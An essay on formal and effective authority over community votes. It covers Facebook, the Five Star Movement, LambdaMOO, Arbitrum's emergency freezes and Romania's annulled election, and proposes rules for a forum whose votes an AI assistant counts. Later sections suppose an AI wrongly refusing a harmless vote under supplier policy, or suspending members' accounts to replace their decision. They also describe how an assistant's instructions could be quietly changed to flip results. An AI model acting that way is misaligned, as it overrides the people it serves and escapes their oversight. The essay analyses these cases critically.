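There is some justification for a threshold, since without one, 669,000 volunteers, probably the most annoyed people on the site, would have decided for a billion. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have been a better way to learn what users wanted. Facebook could have run that survey, or let a random panel of users study the proposal and decide. Instead, it kept a rule that stopped the voters from deciding for the majority who hadn't voted, but gave neither group any power over the company.

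How hard a turnout threshold is to meet depends on how many people are likely to vote. Members of the Five Star Movement easily exceeded a quorum of more than half, but they had signed up to take part in politics. Facebook's 30 percent threshold was harder to meet than it looks by comparison, because most of its users had signed up to see their friends' photographs.

### Formal and effective authority

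Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules, and effective authority is the ability to determine what happens. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in a 1997 article about firms. In their model, a boss has the right to overrule an employee, but if the employee knows much more about the choice, the boss usually approves the employee's proposals, so the employee has the real authority.

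Members who vote on a leader's proposals can have formal authority but little influence over the outcome. Five Star members voted about seventy times between the end of 2012 and early 2017, and many of those votes were formally binding. Yet the questionnaires they used to vote on the party's programme reflected an expert's opinion on the party's blog, regardless of what other members had written in the comments. On defence, the blog stated the party's official position before members had voted on it.

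"Binding" and "advisory" describe only a vote's formal status. The United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, but the government had promised to carry out the result, and Parliament would have found it very hard to ignore. Nearly the opposite happened after the Genoa vote, when a court upheld the winner's formal rights but she still didn't become the party's candidate.

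An administrator, like the members, can hold a formal power without being able to use it. A British monarch can formally refuse to sign a law, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried today would probably lose the power or the throne. Online administrators usually have the practical power to override a vote, even if they have given up the formal right. LambdaMOO's wizards promised in 1992 to stay out of social decisions, but they kept the passwords, and only their own restraint stopped them from going back on the promise.

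### Is an unused power harmless?

Suppose the owner of a community's site has carried out all 20 of the members' votes over five years, including several that she disliked, and may never override one. Do the members govern themselves if she still can?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that a community keeps no authority if an administrator can override its vote. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an idea of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. It holds that you are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this condition domination, and freedom from it non-domination.

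An administrator's power to override votes changes how people behave even if she never uses it. A slave who depends on his master's good mood learns to flatter him and avoid certain subjects, and members of the community may do the same. If nobody has ever proposed removing the administrator, her perfect record of respecting votes may show only that members haven't held the votes she would mind losing.

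Pettit accepts some powers to interfere. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse him a drink tonight but isn't his master, because the man set the terms and can end them. The owner's account could work the same way. Someone has to delete spam and restore the site after a crash, and the owner would be serving the members when she used the account if they could decide what she may do with it and take it away from her, but at present they can do neither.

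Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a kind master who would never interfere restricts a person's freedom less than a cruel one who interferes constantly. By the same reasoning, a power is weaker than it looks when its holder would lose a lot by using it. If voiding one poll would drive half the members away, the owner will probably put up with a result she dislikes.

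The four cases give this reply only partial support. Arbitrum's foundation backed down after a weekend of public anger in which the token's price fell by 18 percent, although it never said that the price was the reason. Grillo went ahead in Genoa, and his party suffered for it at the election. Either he misjudged the damage or he thought control of the party was worth it, and a power like his is worrying either way. Facebook had almost nothing to lose.

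The cost of overriding a vote also protects big decisions better than small ones. Suppose each member pays $5 a month towards the site, and 20 would leave if the owner voided the vote on the fund. She would lose $1,200 a year. But nobody would leave because she changed the date of a quiz. She could override a dozen decisions of that size without losing any money, and the members might notice only later how many of their votes she had ignored.

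Pettit's argument can prove too much. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that any sufficiently large group could dominate an individual if its members chose to act together. Seventy members could gang up on one, and no set of rules entirely removes that possibility. If the possibility alone is enough for domination, then everyone is dominated, and domination no longer explains what is wrong with the owner's account.

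Domination probably comes in degrees. Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, argues that it depends partly on how hard it is to leave the relationship. A slave can't leave, while a member of an online forum can leave in a minute, though she may lose ten years of friendships and writing. On that view, the forum's owner dominates its members a little, but much less than an employer or a government could.

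Pettit and his critics also disagree less than they seem to. If the members can reliably penalize the owner for an override, they have some control over her power, which is what Pettit wants. If the penalty depends on whether a journalist happens to take an interest, they are still relying on luck. So it matters whether the members can impose the penalty themselves, and that depends on what they keep when she overrules them.

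### What the members had left

When a community loses the final say, its members may still be able to learn what the administrator did, make their complaints public, leave, or help change the rules.

| Community | Information | Publicity | Exit | Power to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star, 2017 | The announced winner, but no way to check the count | National press and a court case | A separate list without the party's symbol | Little at first, but enough to abolish the guarantor in 2024 |
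| LambdaMOO, 1996 | The wizards' notice and their reasons | Discussion lists on the site | Leaving, or voting to shut the site down | Petitions, subject to the wizards' veto |
| Arbitrum, 2023 | Token transfers on a public ledger | Social media and the trade press | Selling the tokens at a falling price | Votes on the new proposals |
| Facebook, 2012 | The announced totals | International press | Closing an account and losing contacts there | None after the vote, only comments |

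Access to information helped Arbitrum's holders most. People who studied the blockchain had noticed the transfers before the foundation explained them, so it couldn't deny that the tokens had moved. In the Five Star Movement, by contrast, only the company that ran the platform had access to the list of voters and the voting records, and nobody outside could inspect the code. Leaders who could secretly change the count wouldn't need to overrule a vote openly. Deseriis stresses that this doesn't prove anyone changed a count, although some party insiders suspected it.

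Publicity does little to restrain an administrator who can ignore it without serious consequences. The press covered Facebook's vote widely, and the company went ahead anyway. Its users could leave only one at a time, each giving up a network that the others were still on. Arbitrum's token holders could sell within minutes, and every sale pushed down the price of the foundation's own tokens.

Another drawback of leaving is that people usually lose their vote. The economist Albert Hirschman made a version of this point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The threat of leaving can make an organisation listen, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation stops hearing their complaints. A token holder who sells in anger can no longer use those tokens to vote against the next proposal. Cassimatis kept her independence but could no longer influence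 the party from inside.

The power to change the rules is the most valuable of the four because members can use it to regain the other three. Administrators also have the most reason to take it away. Facebook's last vote was partly about whether to keep holding votes. Five Star members kept this power, but using it against Grillo took seven years, a new leader and two ballots.

### The owner and the honest assistant

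In the poll that the owner closed, the assistant counted correctly, and it would do so whichever method she used to get her way. She could void the result, or she could have left hosting off the ballot. She could also pay a moderator on Monday and ask the members to ratify the payment on Friday, or require 75 members to take part for a vote to count, knowing that 71 usually do. If a dozen of the 100 accounts belong to people who have forgotten about the site, she wouldn't need to require a high percentage, because she would be measuring turnout out of 100 when at most 88 people could vote.

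An honest count still helps the members when an administrator can override their vote. Because they can check the totals, the administrator has to overrule them openly. The members who are overruled then have a reason to object and evidence to show other people.

The evidence of a vote has to be somewhere the administrator can't reach. If the list of votes exists only on the site, she can delete it together with the poll. The assistant could email the full list to all 100 members as soon as voting closes. The administrator could still change the assistant's instructions beforehand, so members should notice if the email doesn't come.

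The owner's power is also limited because another member holds the bank card, so closing the poll doesn't move any money. If the card holder thinks the vote was valid, she can pay for hosting anyway, or at least refuse to pay for a moderator. Although the owner formally controls the poll, she needs the card holder's cooperation to replace the members' choice with her own. The card holder's effective control of the fund is awkward, however, if she is the one who dislikes the result.

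What the members can take with them if they leave matters just as much. If the owner registered the site's name and has the only copy of its archive, the members would have to start again from nothing, much as Cassimatis had to campaign without a symbol that voters recognised. If several members keep a recent copy of the posts and a way to contact everyone, they could open a new site within days. The owner knows this, so the copies make her less likely to overrule the members even if nobody ever uses one.

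In 1996, LambdaMOO's wizards rejected a "wizard machine" that would run powerful programs with no human involvement, because they weren't willing to accept the risks. Giving the administrator account to the assistant, which has no favourite among the three options, is a similar idea, and here it might achieve very little. Whoever pays for the server can switch the assistant off or rewrite its instructions, so the owner would keep her override unless the members also took over the server. Until they do, their best protection may be the bank card and a copy of the archive. If the owner closes the poll on hosting again, they can vote to spend the money on hosting somewhere else.

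## Who should have the final say, and within what limits?

The owner who closed the poll may have had a good reason. Suppose she had learned that a salesman at a hosting company controlled 12 of the accounts that voted for hosting. Without them, hosting would have 18 votes and the gathering 27, so paying the hosting bill would reward the salesman for cheating. The community needs somebody who can step in when this happens, but she could have done so without closing the poll for good.

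### Four ways to override a vote

People use "override" for at least four powers, which take very different amounts of control away from the voters.

| Power | What the owner does about the vote for hosting | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds back the payment for a week while members check the 12 accounts | The voters, whose decision stands if the check finds nothing |
| Return | Asks the members to vote again without the fake accounts | The voters, in the new vote |
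| Annul | Declares the result void and leaves the money in the fund | The owner, unless someone calls another vote |
| Substitute | Pays for a moderator | The owner |

A pause leaves the members' decision intact, so reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a short one. A new vote throws away the ballots of 59 honest people, so whoever orders one should have evidence of a fault big enough to change the winner. If hosting leads by three votes, twelve fake votes could change the winner, but one could not.

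Annulling a result ends the matter without asking the members again. It also isn't neutral, because it keeps the money in the fund, which wasn't an option on the ballot. Annulment makes most sense when no new vote could make the result acceptable, for example because the result would be illegal.

To justify replacing the members' choice with her own, the owner would have to show that theirs can't stand, that hers is better, and that she is entitled to make it. She could rarely show all three unless the ballots themselves determine the right answer. In the Oakland school board case, for example, the judge replaced the declared winner with the candidate whom voters had chosen under the city's own rules.

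The weaker powers can turn into the stronger ones. Suppose turnout varies from week to week, so hosting has a 60 percent chance of winning any new vote. An owner who may demand one new vote has a 40 percent chance of defeating hosting. If she may demand up to three, and stops as soon as hosting loses, her chance is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. A pause can also work as a veto if the hosting company's offer expires during the pause.

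### Who could hold these powers?

The members have the best claim to choose between lawful options, because it is their money and they have to live with the result. But they are badly placed to protect a minority from the majority. If 60 members vote to expel the 11 who complained about the last poll, asking the 60 to review their decision won't help the 11. The members also can't act quickly in an emergency, since a hundred people can't meet at midnight to stop a payment.

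A small elected committee could have the final say. It can look at private evidence, such as the salesman's login records, and the community can vote it out if it abuses its position. But the majority that wins every vote on the fund can also elect the whole committee, so the committee is more useful in emergencies than for protecting rights.

Courts are better at protecting rights, since most judges don't depend on the current majority for their jobs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who opposes letting courts strike down laws, points out that judges who disagree also decide by majority vote, with far fewer voters. For an online community, a lawsuit could also cost more than the whole fund.

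The owner's best argument is legal liability. If the members vote to share pirated films, the studios could sue her, and it seems unfair to make her carry out that decision. But as with LambdaMOO's wizards, this justifies only a veto over results that would get her into legal trouble, not a say in whether the members choose hosting or a gathering.

An AI system has no personal ties to the forum's members and nothing to gain from any option. It can apply the same standard to founders and newcomers at any hour. However, the members can't hold it responsible for a bad decision, and its impartiality depends on the people who control it.

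The company that supplies the AI knows the most about how it works and can fix a fault in thousands of communities at once. But one business decision could also change vote results in all of them, and the company owes their members little beyond its terms of service.

None of the six should hold all four powers. It would be safer to let the owner or a committee pause a result, let an independent panel or a court annul an unlawful one, and let the voters choose between lawful options. The voters would then have the final say on what the community does, subject to the court's final ruling on whether it is lawful.

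### A freeze at 11:26 at night

The blockchain network Arbitrum has a Security Council that can act in emergencies. Token holders elect its 12 members, and any nine of them can change the network's core software immediately. On 18 April 2026, a thief took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a project that issues a token backed by ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The council froze about 30,766 ETH of the proceeds, worth $71 million, which the thief was holding on Arbitrum.

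Arbitrum's official notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26pm US Eastern time on 21 April, which is a day late. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives it as 11:26pm on 20 April and says the announcement came late on Monday night, which was 20 April. At 11:26pm Eastern that night, it was 3:26am on 21 April in UTC, the standard world time, so the notice seems to have combined the UTC date with the Eastern time.

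The council temporarily rewrote the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so it could send a transaction in the thief's name. It moved the ETH to an address that only a further governance decision could unlock, then restored the original program. Nine members voted in favour, exactly the number required, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

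Critics thought the council should have asked the token holders first. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, replied that a public proposal would have warned the thief, who would have moved the money before anyone could vote. CoinTurk's *Arbitrum’da 30.000 ETH’lik ani müdahale sonrası merkeziyet tartışması yeniden alevlendi* reports his answer and adds that the council was first inclined to do nothing. His argument is convincing for a freeze, but it wouldn't have justified giving the ETH to anyone, because once it was frozen the thief could no longer move it and there was time to vote.

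On Arbitrum's forum, Robby Greenfield supported the freeze but pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate anybody. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to. The freeze had no end date, so the ETH would stay where it was until token holders agreed to move it.

In a preliminary vote, 90.96 percent favoured releasing the ETH to a fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then, lawyers for people with unpaid US court awards against North Korea had served a notice forbidding the DAO to move it. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move USD71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that the lawyers argued the ETH was North Korean property because public reports blamed the theft on North Korean hackers. Aave LLC, part of the group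 behind a lending service left with bad debts by the theft, objected that a thief doesn't own what he steals.

On 8 May a federal court in New York allowed a binding vote on moving the frozen ETH to Aave LLC, which would have to hold it until the court permitted its use. Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero and colleagues (2026) asked the token holders to vote on that transfer in an amended version of *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*. The court did not decide who owned the ETH, so the token holders could decide only who would hold it.

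The court also ruled that voting would not violate the notice. Voters had reason to worry because the suit treated the DAO as a general partnership, according to ForkLog, and partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. One delegate in the same forum discussion supported the transfer partly because it would reduce the DAO's role in a legally uncertain situation.

The council used its power again on 30 October 2026 (UTC), freezing 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens after a theft from the exchange Binance. By 2 December the vote to return them had 160.6 million tokens in favour and had passed its quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, and no money could move for at least 18 days after that.

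This time the proposal dealt with the legal risks from the start. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the proposal forbade any transfer while a court order prevented one, and that Binance promised to cover the legal costs of the council's members, the foundation and the developer. The council can freeze money overnight, but releasing it takes weeks of votes and may need a judge's permission. The delay is reasonable protection against a hasty payment, but it can be hard on someone whose money the council has frozen by mistake.

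### An election annulled after the count

Unlike Arbitrum's council, which stopped a thief, Romania's Constitutional Court set aside an election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist few had expected to do well, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later it annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

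The court relied on documents from the country's defence council, not on evidence of miscounting. The documents described covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal campaign money in Georgescu's favour, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. Romania held the election again in May 2025. Officials barred Georgescu from standing, the court upheld the ban, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

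The annulment has a serious defence. An accurate count does not make an election fair if one candidate can secretly break the spending rules that bind the others. The court also acted at the last moment it could without removing an elected president, and it let voters choose again instead of naming a winner. Germany's court, by contrast, had a sitting parliament to consider when it let the 2005 election stand.

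Critics said the evidence was thin. Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe legal body casts doubt Romanian election annulment* (2025) quotes Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, who found "no concrete evidence of Russian interference" in the documents. Even good evidence of interference wouldn't show how many votes it had changed. A court can't subtract the votes of people persuaded by a video the way it can subtract 12 fake ballots. If judges don't have to show any effect on the result, they could annul almost any election in which someone broke the campaign rules.

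The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe. In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), it concluded that courts should have the power to cancel results only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules, according to Lupășteanu (2025), in *The power of constitutional courts to invalidate elections*. The Commission also warned against relying on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders could not verify it.

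Romania Insider and the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, in its *Venice Commission*, concluded that the court had broken several of these principles. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) makes clear that the commission itself did not examine the facts of the Romanian case or the court's decision.

The annulment would be easier to defend if the same candidates had stood again. The ban on Georgescu may have been lawful, but people who voted for him in November couldn't do so again in May. Ordering a new vote while removing the previous winner from the ballot comes close to substituting another outcome.

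### Who controls the assistant?

When a judge overrides a vote, everyone knows who did it because judges sign their rulings, but a change to an AI system can override a vote without anyone knowing who made the change.

A new version of the model might count "hosting, unless the gathering turns out cheap" as a vote for the gathering when the old version counted it as a vote for hosting. An instruction to ignore members who haven't posted for a year could remove four hosting voters, and the gathering would then win 27 to 26. If somebody cuts off the assistant's access to members' emailed replies, those votes won't be counted.

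Members can find out who has the final say in practice by asking who could make the assistant announce a different winner without anyone else's agreement. The list might include the owner, the company that supplies the model, and a volunteer who set up the assistant two years ago and still has the password. If the members can't check the votes themselves, any of these could decide the result, even though the members never chose them to.

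Bachmann and colleagues identify many points at which the people affected by an AI system could make the decisions themselves. These people could decide whether to use AI for the task at all, what data to train it on, what goals to give it, and how it should behave in use. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the same people also decide how much weight each group's views get, so that nobody can dismiss their input with technical arguments.

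A forum that rents a model can decide whether the assistant may handle votes, who writes its instructions and when they may change, but it can't vote on the model's training data. Running an openly available model on a member's computer instead would protect the forum from sudden changes by the supplier, but it would give that member control of the assistant.

### Should an AI refuse to carry out a vote?

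Suppose 60 of the 100 members vote to publish a former moderator's home address and tell the assistant to post it. A decent human clerk would refuse, and a majority vote seems a poor reason for an AI to do something so harmful.

An assistant takes much less control by refusing to help than by deciding what happens instead. If it only declines and tells the members why, they can still discuss the matter, and the moderator has time to get legal help. But if it suspends the 60 accounts to stop them from trying again, it replaces the members' judgement with its own.

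Whether the assistant can only delay a result or can also replace it matters because the assistant will make mistakes. Suppose the community holds 200 votes over several years, and two of them would do serious harm. The assistant catches both, but it also wrongly objects to 5 percent of the other 198, or about 10. If an objection only delays the result until a person reviews it, stopping the two bad decisions means ten unnecessary short delays. If the assistant instead carries out its own choice each time it objects, it replaces ten good decisions to prevent two bad ones.

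Even refusing can give the assistant too much power. If only the assistant can send the money, its refusal is a veto, so a person must also be able to make the payment. The assistant may also be applying its supplier's policy without the members realising. For example, a model trained to avoid gambling might refuse to organise a charity raffle, and the supplier would then have overruled a harmless vote.

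If the assistant refuses to act on a vote, it should still publish the totals and report its suspicions separately, just as election officials have to certify results even if they suspect fraud. Members can't judge whether it was right to hold back a payment if they don't know how the vote went.

Stopping doesn't help when the delay itself causes harm. If the host will delete the site at midnight unless somebody pays, ten years of posts could be lost while the members discuss what to do. The members can authorise the assistant in advance to take the smallest step that keeps their options open, such as paying for one month. They can still choose a different host next week.

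### Human approval in name only

Referring a decision to a person works only if that person examines it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They often follow bad advice from an algorithm and reject good advice.

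Green thinks policies that require human oversight can make things worse, because the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer rather than the officials who bought the system. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works, and would then let the public review the plan.

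Newer evidence supports his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Real employers might be more careful than people in an experiment, though they also have less time for each decision.

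Several approvals may be no better than one if everyone relies on the same source of information. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a transfer that several people, including its chief executive, had approved. Hackers had tampered with the web page used to review the transfer, so it showed a routine payment while the approvers were signing away control of the wallet. The attack didn't require AI, but a person who approves an assistant's totals after reading only the assistant's own summary is just as exposed.

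A similar worry came up during the preliminary vote on Arbitrum's frozen ETH. With two days to go, more than 1,600 addresses had voted in favour. One forum participant objected that the money would go to a wallet with several signers, and that nobody could link some of the signers' addresses to the organisations named in the proposal. Other voters may have checked this and been satisfied, but the vote totals don't show how many did.

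Human review can work when reviewers see the original evidence and have the authority to disagree with the software. In North Carolina's signature pilot, reviewers looked at the signatures themselves, voted in open meetings, and reversed nearly all of the software's rejections.

A community can test the person who reviews its voting results by having someone else plant ten false totals among them over a year and correct each one before anyone acts on it. If the reviewer catches nine, her approval is worth having, but if she catches only two, the community should stop telling its members that a person checks every result.

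### Draft rules for 100 members

The community could adopt these rules before its next vote:

1. The owner may pause a result only if she has evidence of fake or altered votes, or if carrying it out would break the law or pay a fraudster.
2. Within 24 hours she must email every member her reasons and the evidence for them.
3. The pause ends after seven days, and she may not pause the same result twice.
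4. Any member, including the owner, may appeal to a panel of three members chosen by public lottery. It excludes the owner, anyone who controls the assistant and anyone with money at stake. The panel may end the pause, order one new vote or annul an unlawful result, but it may not choose another option.
5. Nobody may change the assistant's model, instructions or access while a vote is open. A public log records who made every other change and why, and two members keep copies.
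6. A majority of votes cast can end the owner's power to pause. She can't pause that vote, and neither she nor the assistant may run it.

If the grounds are named in advance, the owner can't close a poll merely because she prefers a moderator. Honest people could still disagree about whether 12 accounts look fake, and no list covers every emergency. A strict list might have prevented Arbitrum's council from saving $71 million. A forum with a small fund can accept that risk more easily than a network that holds billions.

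Written reasons give the members something to challenge. They don't guarantee honesty, since an AI can produce a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds, so the owner has to send the evidence too. Some evidence, such as login records, could reveal how people voted. She may have to show that evidence only to the panel, and everyone else will have to trust the panel.

The seven-day limit addresses the objection that a pause can become a permanent veto. But seven days is still long enough for the community to lose a hosting offer that expires on Wednesday. The panel could rule sooner, but only if its members are available and willing.

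An appeal keeps the owner from being the only judge of her own decision, and the lottery makes it harder for her to fill the panel with friends. If 30 of the other 99 members always side with her and everyone is eligible, they will have a majority on the panel about 22 percent of the time. That risk is much smaller than if she appointed the panel, but it isn't negligible. The panel can also be wrong even when she has no influence over it, and then three people will have blocked a decision that 71 made.

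The log makes it harder to change the result through the assistant's settings. But someone who controls the server could leave a change out of the log, and the supplier might update the model without telling anyone. Members can catch many such changes by keeping 50 old ballots whose meaning they have agreed on and running them through the assistant before each vote. This test wouldn't detect an instruction that affects only next Friday's poll, so members still need to check the count.

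Letting members vote to end the owner's power answers Pettit's complaint about masters, because she would hold that power on terms that the members set and can withdraw. But it also lets a majority remove a protection that others rely on. If 51 of 100 members wanted to do something unlawful with the fund, they could abolish the pause first. A 30-day delay before abolition takes effect would give the other 49 time to go to court or leave with a copy of the archive.

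The owner can still ignore all six rules until the members move the site to a server account that several of them control together.
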